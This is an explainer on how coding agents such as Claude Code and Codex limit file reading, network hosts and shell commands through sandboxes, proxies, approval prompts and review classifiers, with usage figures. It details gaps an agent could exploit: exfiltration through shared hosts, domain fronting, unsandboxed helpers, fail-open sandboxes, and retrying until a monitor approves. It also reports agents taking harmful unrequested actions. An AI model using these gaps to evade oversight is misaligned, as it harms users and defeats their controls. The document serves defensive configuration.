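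A downloaded project can include its own settings file, which a stranger may have written. Claude Code applies the file's deny rules immediately but applies its allow rules only after the user trusts the folder. The file can also loosen the sandbox, but Claude Code ignores those settings if an administrator has used managed settings to forbid commands from running outside the sandbox. This protection has worked in this way since version 2.1.285.

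Users who don't want to manage these lists can turn on `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`. Claude's file tools then can't read outside the working folders in any permission mode. If the sandbox is on, shell commands also lose access to the home folder and other places that hold users' files, with some exceptions. A `.env` file inside the project still needs its own rule because the setting doesn't hide it.

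Codex offers a similar choice through named profiles. A profile can mark paths or patterns as unreadable while commands can still write in the project, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* of 5 June 2026.

### What can still read a hidden file

A `denyRead` entry applies only to what runs inside Claude Code's sandbox. File tools and MCP servers run outside it. So do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as before each tool call; language servers, which analyse code; and the command that fills the status line. Anthropic notes that these helper programs run with the user's full access.

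| What reads the file | Permission rules | Claude Code's sandbox | A boundary around all of Claude Code |
| - | - | - | - |
| Shell commands and the programs they start | Check the command's text | Covers | Covers |
| Built-in file tools | Cover | Doesn't cover | Covers |
| Local MCP servers | Check the call, but not which files the server opens | Doesn't cover | Covers |
| Hooks, language servers and status-line commands | Don't apply | Doesn't cover | Covers |
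| Shell commands that the settings exclude from the sandbox | Check the command's text | Doesn't cover | Covers |

The last column covers running all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic recommends one of these for sessions without permission checks. Claude Code must still be able to read the project and its own login credentials, and other secrets are hidden only if the user keeps them out of that environment.

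According to OpenAI, Codex's sandbox covers its built-in file operations as well as shell commands, so a user doesn't need a separate rule for the file tool. Bolin noted that the sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers.

In Claude Code, a permission rule that blocks the file tool from reading a file also keeps that file out of the conversation when the user mentions it in a prompt or has it open in a connected editor. The rule also applies to symbolic links that lead to the file. But it can fail to stop a shell search of the whole folder from reading the file, because the command doesn't name the file. Anthropic describes the coverage of the search tools as "best-effort". Some developers try to hide files with a `.claudeignore` file, which has no effect.

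Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, has its own shell tool. Anthropic says that a rule blocking Claude Code's entire shell tool also blocks Cowork's. This lets an administrator stop shell commands in both products with one managed rule. Rules that allow shell commands in Claude Code don't carry over to Cowork.

A user can hide an environment variable by naming it in `sandbox.credentials`, and Claude Code then removes it before each sandboxed command starts. MCP servers and hooks still receive the variable because they run outside the sandbox. The `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` setting strips credentials from every program Claude Code starts, whether or not the sandbox is on. Claude Code can also give a command a placeholder and insert the real value into approved requests, which is a form of credential broker.

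### When the sandbox can't start

A path rule in the sandbox does nothing if the sandbox isn't running. Claude Code's sandbox needs two extra packages on Linux, and if one is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default. It does the same on unsupported systems, including Windows without WSL2. A team could share path rules with every developer and still leave one who is missing a package unprotected.

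The setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit at startup in these cases, but Claude may still ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. In Manual mode the user sees a prompt, but if an existing allow rule matches the command, it reruns without one. An organisation that wants to prevent these reruns also has to set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Commands that the settings exclude from the sandbox still run outside it.

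Bubblewrap can fail on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, even when the packages are present. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu's default security policy has stopped bubblewrap from creating the isolated view it needs. Anthropic tells users to add an exception for bubblewrap alone, while OpenAI gives a command that turns the restriction off for every program on the machine. Anthropic's method keeps more of Ubuntu's own protection.

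If bubblewrap is missing, Codex shows a warning and tries its own copy. That copy also fails if the system blocks the isolation it needs. Inside a container, where the sandbox may not work, OpenAI suggests relying on the container and turning Codex's sandbox off, but warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's login.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime handles a bad configuration more cautiously than Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which tends to let work continue. If the default settings file doesn't exist, the runtime starts with its strict write limits and no network access. If the file is empty or invalid, the runtime doesn't start. A mistake in the settings therefore tends to stop work, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

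A user can test the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in the home folder, which should fail. Typing the command at Claude Code's own prompt isn't a reliable test, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox. Creating a file tests only the write limit, so to check that a secret is hidden, the user would have to ask Claude to read a harmless decoy file in a blocked folder, once through a shell command and once through the file tool.

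### Defaults by product and date

| Product and date of documentation | Reading | Writing | Known credential locations | If the sandbox can't start |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Claude Code as installed, sandbox off (25 November 2026) | File tool asks outside the project; shell commands have the user's full access | Edits need approval in Manual mode; no operating-system limit | Readable to shell commands | Doesn't apply |
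| Claude Code with the sandbox on (21 October and 28 November 2026) | Most of the machine for shell commands | Project, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | Readable until the user lists them | Commands run without it unless the user forbids this |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime (19 November 2026) | No default in Anthropic's guide | A few of its own folders until the user adds more | No default in Anthropic's guide | Refuses to start with an invalid settings file |
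| Codex on the user's machine (May and June 2026) | Almost anywhere | Project and temporary folders | Readable until a profile blocks them | On Linux, shows a warning and tries a bundled copy of bubblewrap |
| Codex cloud (7 June 2026) | OpenAI's container, not the user's machine | OpenAI's container, not the user's machine | Codex removes secrets configured for setup before the agent starts | Doesn't apply |

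## Which network hosts products allow by default

Codex and Claude Code both let commands read most of the disk, so whether secrets stay on the machine depends heavily on which hosts those commands can reach. By default, Codex gives commands no network access, while Claude Code applies no host rules to shell commands. If the user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, the allow list starts empty and each new host must be approved or denied. Claude Code's cloud sessions start with more than a hundred allowed domains.

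### Local defaults

On a developer's machine, a Codex command that needs the network requires approval, according to the June 2026 edition of OpenAI's guide. The developer can instead turn networking on for all commands. A separate network proxy can limit which hosts those commands reach, but it is off by default and has no effect while networking is off.

| Command networking | Network proxy | What commands can reach |
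| - | - | - |
| Off (the default) | Off or on | Nothing |
| On | Off | Any host |
| On | On | Only hosts on the user's allow list |

A developer can easily end up with the configuration in the second row by mistake. Turning on networking to install one library, without knowing about the proxy, lets every later command reach any host.

Claude Code's sandbox controls network access host by host rather than with a single switch. In Manual mode, it prompts the user the first time a command needs a new domain. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, Claude attaches to each command a list of the extra hosts it needs, and the approval classifier reviews the command and the list together. If the classifier approves, the sandbox opens those hosts to that command only, until the command ends. If the command tries to reach a host that isn't on the list, the proxy blocks it without asking for approval,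 and Claude has to run the command again with the host added to the list.

In `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips most prompts, sandboxed commands can contact any host that the user hasn't explicitly denied, even if the allow list is empty. Users can prevent this by setting `strictAllowlist`, and administrators by setting `allowManagedDomainsOnly`. Either setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts in every mode.

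OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox, lets only particular programs contact each host. Under the rules in NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, from March 2026, Git can contact github.com and the Python installer `pip` can contact the Python registry, but the general download tool `curl` can contact neither. When a process tries to connect to a host, the proxy identifies the process's executable file and allows the connection only if the host and the program appear in the same block of the policy. The default policy fully covers Claude Code, but it doesn't let Codex reach its own model, so a Codex user has to write a complete policy first.

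Pairing hosts with programs stops an unrelated script from using a permission meant for Git. It works less well for programs that run other code. For example, the policy lets Node.js contact Anthropic's API, so any JavaScript file the agent writes and runs with Node.js can contact it too.

Docker's sandbox tool prompts the user to choose one of three initial network presets, called Open, Balanced and Locked Down. Balanced blocks all network hosts except those on a baseline list, which includes package managers, code hosts and cloud services.

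### Cloud defaults

Codex cloud lets the container use the network during setup to install the project's libraries, but the agent then works offline by default. A user can turn on internet access for the agent, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three starting lists of allowed domains: an empty list, a preset of sites that developers commonly download libraries from, and a list that allows every domain. The user can also restrict HTTP methods, which mark a web request as, for example, a download or a submission. These defaults date from May and June 2026. By October, Codex cloud could also be set up to connect to a company's internal tools through software from Tailscale, a private-networking company.

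Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, as of the start of December 2026, lists three levels of network access: None, Limited and Full. A new environment starts at Limited with package managers allowed, which gives it access to the domains on the default list. The user can add domains to that list or replace it with their own. The July edition had four levels, and the default was called Trusted. Environments saved under the old level names can still reach the same hosts.

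The None access level doesn't cut a cloud session off completely. GitHub operations go through a separate proxy that the access level doesn't affect. MCP connectors, which link a session to outside services, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers, so the session's list of allowed hosts doesn't apply to them. Claude Code also keeps its connection to Anthropic's API. A user can store a key that a proxy adds to requests for a named host, and storing it generally opens that host at any access level. Somebody who adds a key to make one service work may not realise that this changes the network policy.

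Company administrators can't push a single list of domains to every employee's cloud environments. They can create a shared environment with the right list, but employees can still make their own environments.

### One request through an egress proxy

Suppose Claude Code is running locally with its sandbox on, and the agent runs `npm install` to download a JavaScript library from `registry.npmjs.org`.

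1. Claude Code starts the command without a direct route to the network. On Linux, the command gets its own isolated network with no connection to the real one. On a Mac, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
2. Claude Code sets environment variables that tell programs where to find the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. The `npm` program reads them, connects to the proxy and requests `registry.npmjs.org`.
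3. The proxy compares that name with the denied and allowed domains. If the deny list contains it, the proxy refuses. If neither list contains it, the command waits for a decision or fails, depending on the mode.
4. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses if the name leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses. One of these is the address where a cloud machine can request information about itself, often including temporary credentials.
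5. Otherwise the connection opens. `npm` sets up encryption with the registry, and the proxy passes the encrypted data back and forth without reading it.

A program can ignore the environment variables in step 2, as it could in OpenAI's first Windows prototype. In Claude Code's sandbox, ignoring them gives a program no extra access, because step 1 has already removed every other route to the network.

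Some legitimate programs, including most database drivers and plain `ssh`, ignore the proxy settings and open their own connections, so they fail even when the host is allowed. Traffic that doesn't use TCP, the internet's usual method for reliable connections, can't leave the sandbox either. The usual fix is to run the program outside the sandbox, where neither the file limits nor the proxy applies. On a Mac, for example, Git can't use SSH from inside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests switching the project to HTTPS, or else excluding Git's network commands from the sandbox, which lets them contact any host.

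Claude Code added step 4 later than the others, in version 2.1.284. Before that, its proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name led to. Codex makes a similar check but blocks any name that leads to a private address, even if the name is on the allow list, while Claude Code lets an allowed name reach a company's internal network. OpenAI describes its check as best-effort. Whoever controls a domain can change the address behind it between the check and the connection, so OpenAI advises adding a firewall at a lower level where that is a realistic threat.

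### Wildcards and exceptions

Large services use many host names, so people write wildcards. This Codex configuration turns on networking, allows the subdomains of one site and blocks one of them:

```toml
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "*.example.com" = "allow", "uploads.example.com" = "deny" }
```

| Requested host | Entries that match | Result |
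| - | - | - |
| `docs.example.com` | Allow `*.example.com` | Allowed |
| `uploads.example.com` | Allow `*.example.com`, deny `uploads.example.com` | Blocked |
| `example.com` | None | Not allowed |
| `eu.uploads.example.com` | Allow `*.example.com` | Allowed |

In Codex, a deny entry always overrides an allow entry. In the third row, `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not the bare domain, which needs either its own entry or the form `**.example.com`. The result in the last row depends on the wildcard covering subdomains at every depth, as OpenAI's wording suggests. An exact entry matches only the host it names, so the block on `uploads.example.com` doesn't apply to a regional server one level down. Denying `**.uploads.example.com` blocks both.

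According to Anthropic, Claude Code's `deniedDomains` setting blocks a host even if a broader wildcard would allow it. Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* also states that deny rules override allow rules.

Unlike Claude Code's file rules, Codex's host rules don't let a narrower entry make an exception to a block. If a user denies `*.example.com` and allows `docs.example.com`, Codex blocks both. To allow only `docs.example.com`, the user has to leave `*.example.com` off the allow list instead of denying it.

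A network policy can also allow more than it appears to. If an entry in Claude Code's allow list has no port number, it opens every port on that host. Claude Code also combines the lists from several settings files, as it does with paths, so a developer can add domains to a company's list unless an administrator has set `allowManagedDomainsOnly`.

### What a hostname check cannot see

When `npm` contacts the registry over an encrypted connection, the proxy can read the host name and port but not the page or file requested, the account used, or the data sent. A proxy that allows github.com therefore can't distinguish downloading a library from uploading the project's `.env` file to a stranger's repository.

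A program may also be able to reach a site that isn't allowed by giving the host name of one that is, because many unrelated websites share the same delivery networks. Anthropic calls this domain fronting. Whether it works depends on the network behind the allowed site, so a short allow list reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### What decrypting adds, and what it costs

A proxy can inspect more of the traffic if it decrypts it and encrypts it again before sending it on. It can then allow some requests to a host and refuse others, keep a useful log, and add credentials without exposing them to the agent.

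OpenShell's default policy restricts which requests programs can send to some hosts. Its proxy decrypts Git's connections to github.com and permits only the two kinds of request that Git needs for cloning and fetching. Pushing needs a different request, so it fails. The policy also gives GitHub's command-line tool read-only access to GitHub's API. Blocking by HTTP method alone would be much less precise. Git uses POST, which is normally used to submit data, even to fetch code, so a rule against POST would break cloning. A rule that allowed only GET, the method for retrieving a page, would still let a program send data in the URL it requests.

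However, OpenShell leaves many other connections encrypted. The policy section for installing Python packages lets Python and its installers contact github.com without inspection. Judging by the published policy, the limit on pushing applies to Git's connections to the site but not to a Python program's. The Python program would still need a credential that GitHub accepts to upload anything.

A decrypting proxy takes work to set up. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it checks the site's certificate to make sure it has reached the right server. The proxy substitutes its own certificate, which programs reject unless someone has set the agent's machine to trust it. According to Anthropic, the proxy must also run outside the agent's environment, and the traffic must go through it, but Node.js's built-in `fetch` function ignores the proxy variables by default. On a Mac, some common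 command-line tools, including GitHub's and Google Cloud's, can fail the certificate check inside Claude Code's sandbox. For people who use a decrypting proxy, Anthropic's fix is the `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` setting.

The proxy also becomes a sensitive machine, because every password and private file that passes through it is briefly readable there.

A proxy that decrypts an agent's traffic still needs rules for what to block. Claude Code has an experimental option that makes its own proxy decrypt traffic to insert credentials, but the option doesn't filter what the agent sends. A company can write its own filter, which may recognise an access key in a standard format but can't reliably recognise unpublished code or customer records.

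A company that wants to inspect network traffic can replace Claude Code's proxy with its own. The company's proxy then has to do all the filtering for the traffic it receives, because Claude Code's domain lists, prompts about new hosts and check for local addresses no longer apply to that traffic. Claude Code uses two proxy ports, and a sandboxed command can connect to either. If the company replaces the proxy on only one port, Claude Code's lists still apply on the other, but they don't limit what a command can reach through the company's proxy.

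### Hosts that everybody shares

Agents most need access to the sites where developers publish code. A project may depend on hundreds of libraries from registries such as npm and PyPI, and on source code from GitHub. Anyone can open an account on these sites and upload to it, including someone who wants to receive stolen data or distribute a harmful library. A host rule can't distinguish between accounts because it applies to the whole site.

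Anthropic's default cloud list includes GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, along with `gist.github.com`, where people post snippets of text. It also includes `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`, under which Amazon, Google and Cloudflare serve storage that their customers rent. There is good reason to allow these storage hosts, since libraries and container images are often stored there, but an attacker can rent storage there too. For Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, the list of common dependencies in *Internet Access* also includes `amazonaws.com`.

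Limited blocks connections to a random server but doesn't prevent all exfiltration. The same list of allowed hosts would be much more dangerous on a laptop, where commands can read `~/.ssh`.

Even a site that belongs to the agent's own maker can accept uploads from strangers, as a leak through Anthropic's approved domain demonstrated.

Codex cloud avoids part of the problem by opening the registries in the first of its two phases, before the agent starts. This works well when a project's libraries are known in advance, but badly when the agent finds midway that it needs another. Claude Code's cloud sessions also have a setup script, but the environment's access level applies to both the script and the agent. If that level is None, the script can't install anything, so a user who wants packages from a registry has to leave the registry open to the agent.

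For GitHub, Anthropic uses a proxy that filters requests by what they are for. It allows API requests only for repositories the user has attached to the session, and it keeps the user's real GitHub token outside the virtual machine. It also blocks GraphQL, GitHub's more flexible query interface, so some common commands for handling pull requests don't work. Committed files from other public repositories are still available through a separate domain on the default list.

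Anthropic has loosened one part of this protection. When cloud sessions launched, its *Beyond permission prompts* described a proxy that checked that Git pushed only to the branch configured for the session. The July 2026 guide still had that limit. By December, the proxy rejected tags and branch deletions but no longer limited which branches a push could update. Anthropic now tells users to set that limit on GitHub. If a team relied on the old limit and hasn't protected its main branch, an agent could push changes to that branch.

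### How OpenAI restricts its own agents

In May, OpenAI (2026) published parts of the configuration for its internal Codex policy, which requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The published example allows `login.microsoftonline.com` and `*.openai.com`, and blocks `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text.

When a policy asks about unfamiliar hosts, an explicit deny entry for pastebin.com adds protection even though the allow list already omits the site. The entry blocks the site without asking anyone, whereas leaving it off the allow list only triggers a question, and a tired user or a mistaken reviewer could approve the request. Deny entries make sense for sites that have little role in the work and are convenient for moving data out.

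The example's host list doesn't allow GitHub. OpenAI instead lets a few read-only GitHub commands, such as viewing a pull request, run outside the sandbox without approval. This is narrower than opening the whole site to every program, but it depends on matching the text of a command, so it has the weaknesses that Roy and others found in such rules.

The internal policy is looser than Codex's default in that it lets commands contact services on the developer's own machine. Developers often need this access to test a program they are building, but it also lets the agent reach any other service listening on that machine. According to Codex's general documentation, the same setting also allows access to private network addresses.

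OpenAI enforces the policy through settings that employees can't override, and it logs the network proxy's decisions. Its security team uses the logs to investigate alerts and to see how often the proxy blocks a connection or prompts for approval. OpenAI hasn't published those figures, so the policy shows what one maker considers sensible but not how much it prevents.

### Web tools that follow other rules

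An agent can also get information from the web without using the shell. Claude Code's built-in search and fetch tools follow permission rules, not the sandbox's allow list, even in strict mode. A team that wants the same limits on these tools and on shell commands has to set them in both the permission rules and the allow list.

If a user allows the fetch tool to read a domain, Claude Code also adds that domain to the list for sandboxed commands. So a rule meant to let Claude read a documentation site also lets any sandboxed program send data there. The same thing happens when a user answers a question about a new host with "Yes, and don't ask again", because Claude Code saves the answer as a fetch rule. But allowing a domain in the sandbox settings doesn't give the fetch tool permission to read it.

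Wildcards don't carry over completely. A fetch rule for `*.example.com` works in both places, but one for `example.*` affects only the fetch tool.

By default, Codex uses cached search, which looks up pages in an index of web results that OpenAI maintains instead of visiting them live. This works even when commands have no network access. It makes it harder for an attacker to plant a page and have the agent read it minutes later. It should also make exfiltration harder, because a cached search goes to OpenAI, while a live page request goes to the site's owner and can carry data in its address. OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted, since an indexed page can contain hostile instructions. If the user gives Codex full access to the machine, search switches to live results by default. OpenAI's internal policy permits only cached search.

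### Network defaults by product and date

| Product and date of documentation | What commands can reach at first | What happens with an unlisted host | What the host list doesn't cover |
| - | - | - | - |
| Codex on the user's machine (June 2026) | Nothing | The command needs approval | Web search, which uses OpenAI's cache |
| Codex cloud (May and June 2026) | Nothing once the agent starts | Blocked unless the user turns on internet access | The setup phase, which can use the network |
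| Claude Code as installed, sandbox off (October 2026) | Any host, once the command may run | No host check | Doesn't apply |
| Claude Code with the sandbox on (October 2026) | Nothing | The user or the classifier decides; refused in strict mode | Fetch and search tools, MCP servers, hooks, excluded commands |
| Claude Code cloud sessions (December 2026) | Package registries, code hosts, cloud platforms and other listed domains | Blocked | GitHub operations, MCP connectors, hosts with a stored key |
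| OpenShell (March 2026) | Listed hosts, each only from named programs | Blocked | Contents of the connections it doesn't decrypt |
| Docker's local sandboxes (June 2026) | Depends on the preset the user picks | Blocked under Balanced unless the user adds a rule | Doesn't apply under Open, which allows all outbound TCP traffic |

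## How approval prompts work, and what usage records show

Many of these default rules trigger a prompt asking the user for approval. Both products let the user save the answer as a rule that applies to later requests.

### What triggers a question

In Claude Code's Manual mode, edits, most shell commands and web searches need approval. So does fetching a web page, unless it is from a built-in list of documentation sites.

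Suppose Claude proposes to run a project's tests with `npm test`. Claude Code shows the user the command and a short description. Anthropic gives an example with four possible answers:

| Answer | This time | Next time |
| - | - | - |
| Yes | The command runs | Claude Code asks again |
| Yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *` | The command runs | Matching commands run without a prompt in this repository |
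| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs | The approval classifier reviews actions instead of the user |
| No | The command doesn't run | Claude Code asks again |

A user who answers "No" can add a comment. Claude then receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues with the task. Without a comment, Claude Code usually stops and waits for the user.

Codex asks for approval mainly when the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox. It also asks before using a connected tool that is labelled destructive, so this check depends on the tool's maker labelling it correctly. Developers see few prompts during ordinary work, but they also see none when Codex opens a saved cloud credential, because the default sandbox allows that access.

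Claude Code's auto mode leaves one decision about files to the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, as of November 2026, Claude Code asks the first time Claude's file tools try to read something outside the working folders. The user's answer can apply to that read alone or to all later ones. The broadest approval allows later reads outside those folders without asking again, while the broadest refusal turns on `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`. A user's answer about a harmless log file can therefore determine whether the file tools may open `~/.ssh` months later.

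### How one answer becomes a standing permission

In Claude Code, approval for file edits lasts no longer than the session, but saved approval for a shell command or web domain is permanent within the repository where it was given. According to OpenAI, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. They can also add a command to a permanent allow list, which Codex keeps in the user's settings folder. Commands on that list run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

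A standing permission can also cover commands the user never saw. If a user permanently approves `npm test`, that approval still applies after somebody changes the project file that defines what `npm test` runs.

Claude Code offers to save an answer only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow, but users can write much broader rules by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active terminal users had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands as of June 2026. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, for example by allowing any command that starts Python. Allowing a whole language permits nearly as much as allowing every shell command, because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything a shell command can do.

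Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Otherwise, about half did.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent without protections.

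Claude Code suspends these very broad rules while a session is in auto mode, so that the classifier can review the commands, and restores them when the session leaves that mode. A developer with a broad Python rule who switches from auto to Manual mode for a delicate job therefore loses the classifier's check on Python commands, even though Manual mode sounds stricter.

### Claude Code's modes and Codex's policies

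A Claude Code mode determines what happens when an action would normally need approval, whereas in Codex the outcome depends on both the approval policy and the sandbox.

| What happens to a request that needs approval | Claude Code | Codex |
| - | - | - |
| The user decides | Manual | `on-request` |
| A model decides | Auto mode | `on-request` with Auto-review |
| The product refuses | `dontAsk` | `never`, with the sandbox on |
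| The action runs | `bypassPermissions` | `never`, with full access |
| It depends on the kind of request | `acceptEdits` allows edits in the project and asks about most other actions | `granular` asks about chosen categories and refuses the rest |

When Codex's approval setting is `never`, a command that needs to go beyond the sandbox boundary fails if the sandbox is on. The same command runs if Codex has full access, because there is then no boundary.

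Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode keeps a few limits. Block rules still apply, and explicit "ask" rules still produce a prompt. A downloaded project can't start a terminal session in this mode, because Claude Code ignores `bypassPermissions` in a project's settings file.

Codex used to have a policy called `untrusted`, which required user approval before any command outside a list of known safe ones. OpenAI removed it on 20 August 2026 (Crosley, 2026, *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*). Under the `on-request` policy in a writable project, commands that stay inside the sandbox run without an approval prompt. Crosley found that Codex won't start if the old value is still in the settings, so nobody moves to the looser policy without noticing.

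### When nobody can answer

Agents also run overnight or on build servers, where a prompt may get no answer. A non-interactive Claude Code run with no mode set starts in Manual mode and refuses any call that needs approval. Before version 2.1.302, some of these runs could start in auto mode instead. The developer can write allow rules in advance or supply a program that answers the approval requests.

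According to Crosley, Codex's interactive program stalls at the first question when its approval policy is `on-request`. For unattended work, OpenAI documents combining the `never` policy with the read-only sandbox, which lets Codex read files but not change them.

Claude Code puts a time limit on one type of approval prompt. If a command in auto mode would delete the home folder or another critical location, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if the user doesn't answer in time. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses such deletions without asking until the user sends a new message.

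After the classifier refuses three actions in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. As of March 2026, a run with no user present ended at that point, according to Anthropic. By November, Claude Code instead refused the action and let the run continue. The agent can still finish the rest of the job this way, but an agent that has gone wrong also gets more chances to find an action that the classifier accepts.

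### How administrators turn a question into a refusal

In Claude Code, a block rule in managed settings applies in every mode. According to PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, an administrator can also set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` to make Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and projects. The standing permissions that developers have built up then no longer apply.

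Setting only the starting mode does much less, because employees can switch to another mode. To prevent this, the administrator has to turn off `bypassPermissions`, and also auto mode if the company doesn't want a model to decide.

In Codex, the difference between asking and blocking can be a single word. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a file of requirements that users can't override. This example stops the agent from publishing code with Git:

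```toml
[rules]
prefix_rules = [
  { pattern = [{ token = "git" }, { token = "push" }], decision = "forbidden", justification = "A person must publish the code." },
]
```

Codex would ask the user if the rule used `"prompt"` instead of `"forbidden"`. It doesn't accept `"allow"` in an administrator's command rules, so these rules can only tighten the policy. They match a command's text, so they have the usual gaps of such rules. The administrator can also make paths unreadable and allow access to only the domains on a list. On Windows, the rule for unreadable paths covers Codex's file tools but not shell commands.

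An administrator could go further and permit only the `never` policy while forbidding full access. Codex would then refuse every request to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's example instead forbids both `never` and full access, so that users keep getting approval prompts.

A company can distribute these requirements from OpenAI's servers, but Codex starts without them if it has no valid saved copy and can't download one. A company that depends on a block would be safer if it also installed the requirements file on each machine, where Codex can read it without a download.

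### What the usage records show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Auto mode launched between the two reports, so the people still answering prompts may have been a different group, and Anthropic didn't explain how it sampled either figure. The increase therefore doesn't show that users became less careful.

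Anthropic measured an 84% cut in approval prompts with its sandbox. OpenAI has published an illustrative count from its internal use of Codex with Auto-review, in which a second agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

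People use automatic approval more as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, citing Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use agents, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Blockchain News reports from the same study that experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

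Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from checking each step to stepping in when the agent goes wrong. That fits the figures, but a user who gets no prompts can't refuse a step and has to interrupt instead, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic also acknowledges in the study, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may just be changing the default to suit their preferences. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

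A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, a mode that skips approval prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments such as containers. The article doesn't give the share of these sessions that ran in one, so it's unclear how many users exposed their own files.

### Whether a high approval rate means inattention

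Anthropic wrote that approval fatigue appeared "within weeks", and in August it argued that a 97% approval rate suggests many users approve prompts by reflex. It also acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. That weakens the argument, because a careful reviewer would also approve 95 of 100 requests if 95 were harmless.

The same rate fits very different reviewers. These three invented cases each have 100 requests and 97 approvals:

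| Reviewer | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
| - | - | - | - |
| Catches everything | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Misses most of the harm | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmless requests | 3 | 0 | 3 |

OpenAI's automatic reviewer doesn't tire, yet it approved about 99% of requests, so a high approval rate can occur without fatigue. Such a rate is to be expected if most requests are safe, though the reviewer could be wrong about some of them, and OpenAI's staff may do different work from Claude Code's users.

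For comparison, Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for tasks. This shows that users will refuse something they have read. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does, and a rejection may only mean that they want a different design, so it doesn't follow that they should refuse more commands.

To tell careful approvals from reflexive ones, researchers would need to know which requests were harmful. Independent reviewers could label a sample without seeing the users' answers, then count how many harmful requests the users had approved. Response times would also help, because a user who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it. Researchers could also check whether users approve similar requests more readily late in a session. Or they could plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it, as Anthropic did in a study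 of 1,053 paid testers. Neither the 93% nor the 97% figure comes with such measurements for ordinary users.

A company can collect some of this data itself. Codex can log whether each approval came from a user or from the configuration, if the user or company turns logging on. Without that distinction, automatic approvals from a standing rule could be mistaken for those of a person who always agrees.

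Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence than the approval rate that prompts are a burden. Trębacz and colleagues describe people switching to full access or writing broad rules because the prompts frustrated them. These choices don't show how carefully people read the prompts they still answer.

### Harmful actions under manual and automatic review

Anthropic also compared harm in real Claude Code sessions under manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to data use for training and analysis. A model scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database. The figure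 for auto mode sessions was 2.4%. The rate was higher under manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

This is better evidence about safety than an approval rate, because it measures harm. But auto mode was optional at the time, so users had largely chosen which group they were in. Anthropic recommends manual review for sensitive work and high-stakes changes to production systems. If users followed that advice, manual sessions would have had more chances to damage production, even if review was equally good in both modes. Auto mode also doesn't support some older Claude models, so manual sessions may have used weaker models. On the other hand, auto mode allows longer runs, which give each session more chances for something to go wrong.

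The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them harmful. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic didn't publish the numbers needed to rule this out.

Broad standing rules may also let some actions in a manual session through without review, so some of the gap could come from those rules rather than from careless answers to prompts. The result supports auto mode as an alternative to the way people used manual approval, but it isn't a fair test of a person who reads every command. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone that careful.

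Random assignment would remove most of these problems. A weaker alternative is for Anthropic to compare the same users before and after the default changed on 14 August 2026, including only those who had never chosen a mode themselves.

### When to ask and when to block

The best reason to ask users for approval is that they may know something the rules don't cover, such as whether an unfamiliar host belongs to a new supplier or whether a deployment is planned for today. A prompt can also leave a record of who approved an action, which helps in a later investigation, but the record doesn't prove that the person understood what they approved.

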